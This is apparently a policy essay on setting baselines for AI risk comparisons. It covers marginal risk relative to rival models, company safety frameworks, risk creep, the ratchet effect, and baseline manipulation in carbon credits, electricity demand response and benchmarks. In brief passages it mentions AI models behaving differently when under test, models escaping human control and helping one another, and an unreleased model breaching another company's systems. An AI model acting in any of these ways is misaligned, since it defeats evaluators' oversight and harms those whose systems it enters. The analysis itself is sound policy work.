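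Official hurricane forecasts have a similar problem. Forecasters now use AI models to prepare them, so a developer who compares a new AI model with the official forecast is partly comparing AI with AI. As the official forecasts improve, the new model's lead over them shrinks, even if the model is still just as far ahead of what forecasters could do without AI.

### Ways to keep a comparison

Some of these problems come from the experiment's design. METR is considering shorter studies with higher pay. It could also choose the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding them, but the tasks would no longer be the developers' own work. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the study would be less able to detect a difference.

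An evaluator can also measure people before AI arrives and archive the results, along with the tasks, instructions and permitted tools. This has to start early. On the nurse line, collecting the roughly 55,000 urgent cases needed to distinguish the nurses from the new model would take more than three months, and nobody can collect them once the hospital has closed the line.

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. They describe solutions including shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems that track versions. Keeping the tasks secret takes continuing effort. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found test questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one test early.

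Archives also go out of date. Nurses' scores from 2026 are weak evidence of how nurses would handle a new disease in 2030. Software stays useful as a baseline for longer, because a weather agency can keep an old forecasting model that doesn't use AI and run it on this year's storms. But the agency would have to pay to maintain a model it no longer needs for anything else, and the result would still leave out the judgement of human forecasters.

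In a staggered rollout, every site eventually gets the AI system, but in random order, so the sites still waiting serve as a temporary control group. Sánchez describes a trial of this kind at four stroke centres, where software that detects blocked arteries and alerts the team shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes among 243 patients. Because the unaided cases mostly come earlier than the aided ones, the analysis has to account for anything else that changed in the meantime. The last sites also wait longer for any benefit. The method works only once, because after the final site switches, there is no unaided group left to compare with the next version.

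Sometimes the human process still exists but nobody knows which of its decisions were right. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) give the example of bail, where a court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In other cases the truth takes years to emerge, is too expensive to establish, or stays hidden because an organisation doesn't want its staff's accuracy measured. Chen and colleagues propose comparing the AI system with the existing process on things an evaluator can observe, such as whether each gives the same answer when the same case is worded differently. They would call one system better only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, they would call the two incomparable and look for further evidence.

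The method treats the existing process as acceptable, so it can't reveal that both systems are bad. High agreement can also reflect imitation rather than quality. If the AI learned from the human evaluators' past scores, it will tend to agree with them even where they were wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that measures of agreement may then be invalid. They suggest saving expensive expert checks for critical or high-risk cases in which the human and the AI disagree. An evaluator should also check a random sample of the cases on which they agree.

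## Comparing a model with earlier and rival models

A developer that can't find people willing to work without AI can still compare its new model with an earlier or rival one. This estimates the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline. Total risk is harder to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data on how likely they are. But a new model can add almost no risk relative to its predecessor even when both are too dangerous to release.

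### From open models to company policies

The idea gained support in a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined how much these models add to the danger from existing technology such as web search. It concluded that, for many kinds of misuse, there was not yet enough research to tell. The question was relevant to the debate because a government considering limits on open models needs to know what the limits would prevent.

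AI companies then applied the idea to decisions about their own products. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks describing how they will handle severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

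Amazon asked only whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Meta's framework went much further, placing a model at the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this would keep two equally dangerous models from different companies below the threshold, because an attacker refused by one could use the other. The example of the two golf-club thieves raises the same problem. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

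### Before AI or after it

*Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline is a world that includes the riskiest systems already available.

Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack in a given year is 1% without AI. Two companies have models that would help an attacker equally, and the chance is 1.8% whether one or both are on the market. Each model on its own adds 0.8 percentage points to the pre-AI baseline but nothing to the post-AI baseline, which already includes the other model. Both companies can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they have nearly doubled the chance of an attack.

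The post-AI figure is right only for estimating what would happen if one company withdrew its model and the other did not. A government deciding whether to regulate both needs the pre-AI figure. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

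Companies can also use a past year as the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, a rival's release of a dangerous model in 2026 does not affect whether Anthropic's model crosses the threshold.

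Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research compares the pace of progress with the pace in the past. One way to cross it is for progress to double compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In July 2026 the company clarified that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If progress without AI tools would have fallen to a third of its old rate, and the tools bring it back to that rate, they have tripled the pace compared with a world without them, but the threshold is not crossed. This baseline is reasonable for detecting a runaway acceleration, which is the purpose Anthropic gives, but it would be a bad way to measure how much of the research AI is doing.

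### What three companies' policies now allow

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent measures had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped the commitment to keep the absolute risk from Anthropic's models acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

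Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic can go ahead partly on the basis of a marginal-risk argument even when it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high. It must then address further points in its published risk report, including how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as that of the chief executive.

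Comparison with rivals can also make Anthropic's obligations stricter. Two commitments apply to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival. In that case, as in others outside the two commitments, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, although a close race is when a marginal-risk argument is most tempting.

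OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

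These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI also considers rivals in another way. Whenever its safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly, so a rival's carelessness could affect the decision without OpenAI formally lowering its safeguards.

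The clause may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to designate Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The marginal-risk clause covers Critical capabilities as well as lesser ones, so its wording now matters for Astra.

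Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers rival models, among other factors, when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. The company reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Its protection of model weights can count as adequate if it matches that of similar models, whereas OpenAI's protection has to be stronger than the rival's. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That objection is especially relevant to comparisons with rivals, because Google DeepMind has to judge the capabilities and safeguards of another company's model.

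### Does matching a rival leave total risk unchanged?

The companies argue that one developer's safeguards do little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It accepts that this situation has not yet arisen. This second argument is about a company's influence over the industry, so it could justify continuing development even if the company's own model added a good deal of risk.

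The first argument is correct if an equally capable model is free to download, known to every attacker, and easy for anyone to run, because refusing an attacker's request then prevents nothing. Real cases differ from this simple one in several ways, most of which make lowering safeguards more dangerous.

The company has to know what the rival's model can do and how strong its safeguards are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not yet say definitively whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. It would know much less about a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues point out that published results may come from different tests or exaggerate performance, and that companies keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure has reason to overestimate the rival's capabilities and underestimate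 its safeguards, because both errors would help it justify cheaper safeguards of its own.

Attackers must also know about the rival's model and be willing to switch to it. Suppose 100 people ask a well-known chatbot for help with a cyberattack and it refuses. If 30 of them know of an unguarded rival and move to it, the chatbot's safeguards still keep the other 70 from getting help. Removing the safeguards would raise the number who get help from 30 to 100, even though the rival's model is just as capable. The companies' argument holds only if all 100 would switch.

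Switching is irrelevant to harms that happen to ordinary users. Suppose a small company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice to 1 in 10,000 of its 10 million users a year, and a large company's chatbot does so to 1 in 100,000 of its 90 million. The first harms 1,000 people a year and the second harms 900. The small company's poor record would be a bad reason for the large company to lower its standards to match, because doing so would raise the large company's total to 9,000 and the combined total from 1,900 to 10,000.

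Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps. With one model, an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the first step and a 10% chance of completing the second, so the attack succeeds 5% of the time. A second model has the opposite strengths, so the attack also succeeds 5% of the time with it. An attacker who uses each model for the step it is better at succeeds 25% of the time. If a company tests each model separately on the whole attack, the two look equally risky, and the company could wrongly conclude that releasing the second makes no difference.

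The argument fits loss of control even less well. If each dangerous model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, two models have about a 2% chance of at least one escape, and ten have about a 9.6% chance. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also help one another. Google DeepMind seems to treat this kind of risk differently, since it does not list rival models among its considerations for deploying a model that can greatly speed up AI research, although it does include them in its rules for protecting that model's weights.

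The argument is strongest for the theft of weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers take open models into account in this way when they decide on security. They find it less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from giving dangerous answers. Treating security and safety differently makes sense, because the availability of equally capable open weights does not protect a user from bad advice given by another company's model.

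Even accurate comparisons can lower standards throughout the industry, because they let the least careful developer set the baseline for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents it from becoming the new worst developer, but does not specify how much more protective it must be.

### How small steps add up

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that comparisons of this kind could lead to "risk creep", in which a series of increases that each look acceptable compared with the previous step add up to a large rise in risk. For example, if a company's policy let each new model be 5% riskier than the last, and every model used the full allowance, the risk would compound with each model.

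| Models released after the first | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the first model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% riskier | 5% riskier |
| 4 | 5% riskier | 22% riskier |
| 10 | 5% riskier | 63% riskier |
| 20 | 5% riskier | 165% riskier |

Because the increases compound, ten steps of 5% raise the risk by 63%, not 50%. If five companies each release two models a year, and each model may be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, the industry could take all ten steps in one year. This is not a forecast, since many new models are safer than the ones they replace. But a company that checks only the latest step would see the same reassuringly small increase in every row of the table.

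In practice, the hospital might not notice the 5% step either. The invented triage model misses 3 in every 1,000 urgent cases, so detecting a 5% rise in misses would take about 2.1 million urgent cases for each version, more than ten years' worth. Detecting the 63% rise since the first model would take about 17,000, roughly a month's worth. A comparison with the first model is therefore far more likely to reveal the drift, provided the hospital can still run that model.

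### Devices, drugs and railways

Older industries have long judged new products against existing ones. In the United States, the maker of a medium-risk medical device can usually get clearance by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. The older device may have been cleared in the same way, so a modern implant's clearance can depend on a long chain of comparisons.

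The best-known failure is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that reached American patients by this route. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. The case shows that a chain of comparisons can let a bad design through, but one recall is weak evidence about whether devices have become more dangerous on average over the decades.

In drug trials, the drift comes from the margin by which a new drug may be worse than the old one. In the European Medicines Agency's example from the first section, the old drug beats a placebo by at least 10 points and the margin is 4 points. If a second drug is 4 points worse than the original, and a third is 4 points worse than the second, the third is 8 points worse than the original. A fourth could be 12 points worse, and so worse than a placebo, even though every drug passed its trial. Statisticians call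 this biocreep.

Sponsors can prevent this cumulative decline by comparing each new drug with the original or with the best drug available. If a hospital tested its next system against AI-supported screening with the Swedish trial's 20% margin, the two margins together would permit up to 44% more interval cancers than under the original double reading. That is the worst case. A product that passes such a test is often no worse than the old one, and AI-supported screening may well be no worse than double reading.

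European railways have a stricter rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". According to a description quoted by Williams and colleagues, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the rule allows no increase, risk could build up over time only through measurement errors. Those errors can be large. An operator who took "no significant difference" to mean "no worse" would let nearly every 5% increase through.

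The railway rule and the AI companies' clauses both compare a new system with existing ones. The railway rule requires a railway to match good current practice, while the clauses let an AI company point to a competitor with weak protections. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

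### What a percentage reduction hides

Developers often announce that a new model gives some percentage fewer harmful answers than an older one. Even when the measurement is sound, the percentage depends on what the developer counts. Anthropic's uplift figures from the previous section were 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, so Sonnet's figure is 33% lower. But an uplift of 1 means that the model gives no help, so the help itself is 1.53 for Opus and 0.70 for Sonnet, a reduction of 54%. Both percentages are correct, but neither shows how many people succeeded. An uplift of 1.70 could mean that the success rate rose from 1% to 1.7% or from 40% to 68%.

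The total number of harmful answers can also rise even when the rate per conversation falls. Suppose a new chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, down from 2, and monthly conversations grow from 10 million to 30 million. The developer can announce a 50% reduction while the number of dangerous answers rises from 2,000 to 3,000 a month. Whether the public is worse off depends on what the users would have done without the extra 20 million conversations. If they would have used a worse chatbot, the total across the industry may have fallen.

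The choice of test questions can make a new model look better than an old one when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, and their failures are unrelated. To check whether it has fixed the old model's mistakes, a developer tests the new model on the 100 questions the old one failed. The new model will fail about 10 of them, which looks like a 90% reduction even though both models fail equally often on the full set. The developer would find the error by also testing both models on questions chosen without regard to either one's failures.

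### When to compare with the predecessor

The previous model is the right baseline for an update if users would otherwise stay with the old version, but not when a developer is about to open its model to millions of new users, most of whom never used the old version.

The predecessor should also have passed a full assessment. Google DeepMind compares each new version of a model with the last version that was fully assessed, and fully assesses the new one if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Several small updates therefore count together, even if none would have triggered an assessment alone. Because each full assessment creates a new reference point, this method limits drift between assessments but does little about drift over many years.

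Limiting long-term drift requires a fixed reference model. Suppose a regulator lets each release be up to 5% riskier than the last but no more than 20% riskier than the first. If a company uses the full 5% every time, its fourth successor will be about 22% riskier than the first model. The company would have to reduce that successor's risk before releasing it, even though it is only 5% riskier than the third.

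The company should retest the reference model alongside each new one, because attackers keep finding better ways to get past safeguards. For harms that grow with use, the regulator should also compare yearly totals.

A fixed reference model becomes too lenient if models improve. If a new model halves the risk, its successor could double it and still be no riskier than the reference. The regulator can prevent this by replacing the reference whenever a model proves safer in use, and never with a riskier one.

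## Protecting the baseline from manipulation

A company judged against a baseline gains whenever the baseline looks worse. If the nurse line's recorded misses rise from 4 to 5 per 1,000 urgent cases, the triage model's advantage doubles from 1 miss to 2, although the model still misses 3. The company could cause this rise by recording the nurses' mistakes more thoroughly than the model's, or a hospital that wants to close the line could cause it by leaving shifts unfilled. A plaintiff or a rival has the opposite incentive, to make the baseline look better than it was, so a regulator has reason to check baselines from both sides.

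### Judging a company by its own past or by its rivals

A company judged against its own past results has a reason to perform below its ability now. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) described it in economic planning, where planners almost always base future targets partly on current results. A factory that earns a reward for doing well this year therefore faces a harder target in later years.

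Suppose a regulator pays the triage company $10,000 for every miss below a yearly target and charges it $10,000 for every miss above. The model misses 600 urgent cases a year, and the company could cut that to 400 by spending $1.2 million a year on extra checks. If the target stays at 600, the checks earn the company $2 million a year, a profit of $0.8 million. If each year's target is the previous year's result, the company earns the $2 million only once, and then has to keep spending $1.2 million a year just to meet a target of 400. Over a five-year contract, its most profitable plan is to wait until the fifth year to pay for the checks, when no later target depends on the result.

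The regulator could promise not to change the target, but the promise works only if the company believes it. Once a regulator learns that 400 misses are achievable, patients and politicians will press it to demand 400. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied planners who cannot commit in advance to how they will revise targets, and found that firms underproduce to avoid being given harder targets.

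Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment on pay and output requirements, which found substantial ratchet effects without labour market competition and almost none with it. A national regulator can rely on this less, because it is harder for a company to leave a country with strict requirements than to drop a demanding customer.

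Another solution is to judge each company by other companies' results. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes this for regulated monopolies. The price each firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms, so a firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings. In the model, every firm then puts the socially efficient amount of effort into cutting costs.

Suppose three companies run identical triage services in three regions, and each company's target is the average number of misses at the other two. The table shows one company's profit or loss over five years.

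| Yearly target | Checks every year | No checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 600 | +$4 million | 0 |
| The company's own misses the year before | −$4 million | 0 |
| Average of the other two, which make no checks | +$4 million | 0 |
| Average of the other two, which both make checks | −$6 million | −$10 million |

Under the yardstick, the company gains $4 million by making the checks, whatever the others do. If all three make them, each loses $6 million, which the regulator can cover with a fixed fee without weakening the incentive. However, if the companies all agree not to make the checks, they can keep the fee and save the expense.

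The scheme also becomes unfair if the regions differ. If one region has older patients, which leads to 100 extra misses a year at the same quality of service, the company there pays $1 million a year because of its patients' age, and each of the others gains $0.5 million. Shleifer's scheme can allow for differences the regulator can observe. He compares it to the way Medicare, the American public health insurer, pays hospitals by diagnosis group. With AI, the three companies may also all license the same underlying model. A flaw in that model would raise every company's misses and target together, so no company would pay for it.

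### Forest carbon credits

Markets for forest carbon credits have let sellers build their own baselines. Projects in a scheme called REDD+ protect tropical forests and sell a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they keep out of the air. The number of credits depends on how much forest would have disappeared without the project. If a project predicted a loss of 1,000 hectares and the forest loses 600, the project can sell credits for 400 hectares. But if the forest would really have lost 650 hectares without the project, the project saved only 50. Its baseline was 54% too high, and it claimed eight times what it saved.

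West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, compared such predictions with what later happened in similar unprotected forests. For each of 26 project sites in six countries, they combined several control areas into one with a matching history of deforestation. Only six sites showed some evidence of losing less forest than their controls. They could also check the expected credits of 18 projects, which had predicted up to 89 million by 2020. About 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, probably represented real reductions. By November 2021, buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

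Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) called that study's conclusions "patently unreliable", partly because the study covered only about a quarter of the 93 registered projects. Verra certifies the projects, so it has an interest in the answer, but the sample was small. A separate team's study, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. Just 19% met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*.

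*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete estimate of over-crediting, combining six evaluations of 44 projects. It found that 36 of the projects had slowed deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The projects had together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Nine large sellers account for much of the excess, and without them the ratio is about 4.

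Swinfield and colleagues found that a global satellite map showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year inside the project areas, where the projects had reported 0.17%. Critics had argued the opposite, that the global maps used in these evaluations miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues could not repeat the check in the reference areas, the forests from which projects had calculated their baselines, because project documents rarely gave the figures.

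Those reference areas were often poor matches. One project in Peru used forest just outside its boundary, but that forest was much less remote, with an average travel time to healthcare of 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours in the protected forest. Loggers and farmers could therefore reach it much more easily. Across 17 projects, reference areas lost 0.69% of their forest a year while better-matched controls lost 0.41%, though with so few projects the difference could be due to chance. The formulas used to predict future losses probably added more to the excess than the poor matches did. Projects could choose among several approved methods, and most projects could have produced a more believable figure with another approved method or with different settings for the same one.

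A better objection is that outsiders may overlook local threats, such as a dispute over land, that would have destroyed the forest. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. Remoteness was the strongest influence they could measure. If a hidden factor were equally strong, 13 of the 23 projects would still have claimed more than they achieved. If it were three times as strong, 6 would have. Local threats could therefore explain some of the claims but probably not the overall excess. Five of the 23 projects had claimed less than they achieved.

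### The lights at a Baltimore stadium

Grid operators pay customers to use less electricity in emergencies, so they have to estimate how much those customers would have used otherwise. PJM, an American grid operator, offered several methods, including a "same-day" one that used the customer's consumption in the hours around the emergency as the baseline. A customer could therefore appear to make a larger cut by using more electricity just before it.

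The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) investigated Enerwise over its work with the Maryland Stadium Authority, which had signed up to cut its electricity use by 4.6 megawatts. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before an event. Before a test on August 18, 2009, they switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then switched them off 15 minutes before the test began.

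They increased their consumption again before three emergencies in 2010. On one of those days, witnesses saw the lights come on at the Orioles' baseball park although there was no game. PJM rejected the stadium's same-day baseline. Under a different method, the stadium still met its commitment, by then 4.3 megawatts.

Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, give up $20,726 in profit plus interest, and spend $500,000 on better metering and automatic controls. It neither admitted nor denied a violation. Enerwise had made the $20,726 by promising 1.8 megawatts from a second backup generator that the stadium could not reliably run alongside the first. The lights earned nothing in 2009, because Enerwise's customers in the area had together exceeded their commitment by more than the lights added, and nothing in 2010, because PJM noticed.

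A penalty limited to the profit from the lights would therefore have been zero. FERC's investigators still treated the inflated baseline as manipulation, which was sensible because the next customer to try it might be paid. PJM also had the advantage that people can see stadium lights from the street, whereas outsiders can't easily see that a developer has given an old model poor settings before a comparison.

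### Five things to alter

The stadium raised its baseline, and the forest projects chose convenient comparison groups. People can also change the period, the outcome they count, or which baseline they use once they know the results, and all five kinds of manipulation are possible when judging harm from AI.

A developer can lower the baseline by running the older system badly. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten methods of training language models with AdamW, long the standard one. Developers had claimed that many of the newer methods were twice as fast. But in a widely copied setup, changing one setting of AdamW made it up to twice as fast for a small model. No other method was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-adjusted AdamW, and for the largest models tested the figure fell to about 1.1. Chen (2026), in *AutoTuneBench*,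 found that one AI-written program was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as the version it was meant to improve.

The triage company could alter the comparison group by comparing its model only with nurse lines that can't fill their night shifts. If those lines miss 6 urgent cases per 1,000 instead of 4, the model appears to halve the number of misses.

The comparison period matters because, as Wen and colleagues found, training methods may overtake one another several times before training ends. A developer can stop the comparison early, while its own method is ahead, although the researchers don't accuse anyone of doing so deliberately.

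The choice of outcome can mislead even when every number is true. Suppose one of the nurses' 4 misses per 1,000 leads to lasting injury, compared with two of the model's 3. The model has fewer misses but more lasting injuries, so the company would have an incentive to advertise only the total number of misses.

Choosing after the results are known is well documented. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Companies could gain even by submitting identical models, because scores vary by chance and they could publish the highest. These companies selected scores, but someone could select a baseline in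 the same way. The five methods applied to the parking garages gave overcharges from $20 to $42, and a garage owner free to choose afterwards would pick the method that gave $20.

### Manipulation or drift

A bad baseline does not prove that anyone cheated. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) examined 885 papers on AI systems that learn from networks of connected data. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance or differences in how researchers ran their tests, because Ritzert did not correct for the large number of comparisons and used an automated system to collect the scores. Researchers may also have copied an old table, or spent less time adjusting a rival's method than their own.

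The problem occurs in more than one field. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the standard methods performed worse than they should have.

West and colleagues likewise offer three possible explanations for the inflated forest baselines. Developers may have honestly expected past deforestation to continue, kept the same baseline for ten years while conditions changed, or exaggerated the baseline to sell more credits. The evaluations measure how wrong the baselines were, but they can't show how much of the error came from each cause.

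A widely used AI system can also cause drift by changing the outcomes it is compared with. Suppose the triage model takes over the easy calls and passes the difficult ones to the nurses. The nurses' misses rise from 4 to 6 per 1,000, although no nurse has become worse at the job, and the model looks safer by comparison. The baseline would also get worse if people lost the skill to work without AI, or if each model were compared with the one before it and risk rose slightly each time.

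Timing is often the best way to tell manipulation from drift. Drift tends to be gradual and to appear where nobody is evaluating, whereas the stadium switched on its lights soon after PJM announced an emergency. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the people who make them, so errors that nearly always favour one side suggest bias, but a flawed official method can produce the same pattern. A regulator judging outcomes should correct the baseline either way, and needs evidence of intent only if it also wants to punish someone.

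### Safeguards and their costs

| What someone alters | Safeguard | Main cost | Sign that it is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The baseline's level | Audit of raw data | Expert time and access to confidential records | The baseline worsens just before the test, or is worse than published results |
| The comparison group | Baseline set by a third party | Delay, and averages that fit some cases badly | The company chose the group, and it differs from the company's own users |
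| The period | Fixed reference dates | The baseline goes out of date | Moving the dates slightly reverses the result |
| The outcome counted | Several baselines reported together | More data to collect, and no automatic verdict | The definition of harm changes between reports |
| The choice of baseline after the results | Registration in advance | Less freedom to correct honest mistakes | The report gives no reason for its choice of baseline |

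An auditor of the nurse line could listen to a random sample of calls and check that staff counted misses the same way for the nurses and the model. The sample should include the weeks before the comparison, when someone might have let the service decline. It should also include ordinary use, because some AI models behave differently when they appear to be under test. An audit can't recover facts that nobody recorded, such as the losses in many forest reference areas or the unknown costs in price audits, so missing baseline data should count against the party that was supposed to keep it.

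Auditing a fraction of companies can deter manipulation if the penalty is large enough. If auditors examine one company in twenty each year and always detect an inflated baseline, a company that would gain $1 million from cheating should expect to lose money if the total penalty exceeds $20 million. If auditors detect only half of the inflated baselines they examine, the penalty must exceed $40 million.

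One finding supports letting someone other than the developer maintain the baseline. Ritzert found fewer weak baselines on a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best known score, though those datasets may differ in other ways.

Even when an independent body sets the baseline, companies can still choose where they will be judged. In California's forest carbon programme, the state calculated baselines from regional averages. *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimates that projects received excess credits for 30.0 million tonnes of carbon, or 29.4% of the credits analysed. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* describes how developers placed projects on land where the mix of tree species differed from the regional average. If such a forest naturally holds more carbon than average,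 its owner can earn credits for carbon that was never at risk, without falsifying anything. Similarly, if a regulator published one national miss rate for nurse lines, the triage company could beat it by offering its model only in districts with young, healthy patients.

New REDD+ rules have independent data providers calculate the baseline from a whole jurisdiction's deforestation over the previous five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a large improvement but not enough, because a government could join just when it expects deforestation to fall anyway. They would issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forests over the same period. West and colleagues, who also favour observed controls, warn that someone could deliberately damage the control forests. An evaluator can make that harder by keeping the control sites secret until the period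 ends. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports major delays in putting the new methods into practice. Weak baselines have also cost money, with the carbon market falling to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion.

A fixed reference date stops a company from picking a flattering month, and it weakens the ratchet effect because good results no longer raise the target. The reference period should end before anyone knows that it will count. A company that hears in March that its June results will become the baseline has three months to let them worsen. The regulator will eventually have to replace an old baseline, and companies will again have an incentive to underperform as the replacement date approaches. Using other companies' results for the new baseline avoids this, provided the companies are comparable and don't collude.

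Reporting the triage model's results against two baselines, the nurses' 4 misses and their 1 lasting injury, would show that the verdict depends on which outcome is counted. The regulator, not the company, should choose the comparisons and say beforehand which one decides the verdict. Otherwise, each side will cite the comparison it prefers.

To register a baseline in advance, the company files the baseline, outcome and method of calculation with someone independent before seeing any results. Suppose it could otherwise try five unrelated baselines, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement that doesn't exist. The chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. Registration brings the chance back to 5%, but it can also lock in a mistake. Under Chen's rules, a researcher who finds a fault after the protocol is frozen may record it but not correct it. A regulator would do better to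 allow a dated correction with a stated reason, as long as the company publishes the result under both the original and corrected baselines.

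## Writing the baseline into an AI rule

A regulator can prevent many disputes by writing the baseline into the rule before anyone has results to defend. The rule should be specific enough that two people who distrust each other would do the same calculation and get the same answer.

### Drafting the clause

The drafter has eight decisions to make:

1. Name the alternative as a specific service, model or practice. "Standard care" could mean a fully staffed nurse line or one that leaves half its calls unanswered.
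2. Give its population and its dates, which should already have passed. If the new service has younger callers than the old one did, say how to adjust for age.
3. Define the outcome so that staff count it the same way for both services, and choose a period long enough to collect the cases the comparison needs.
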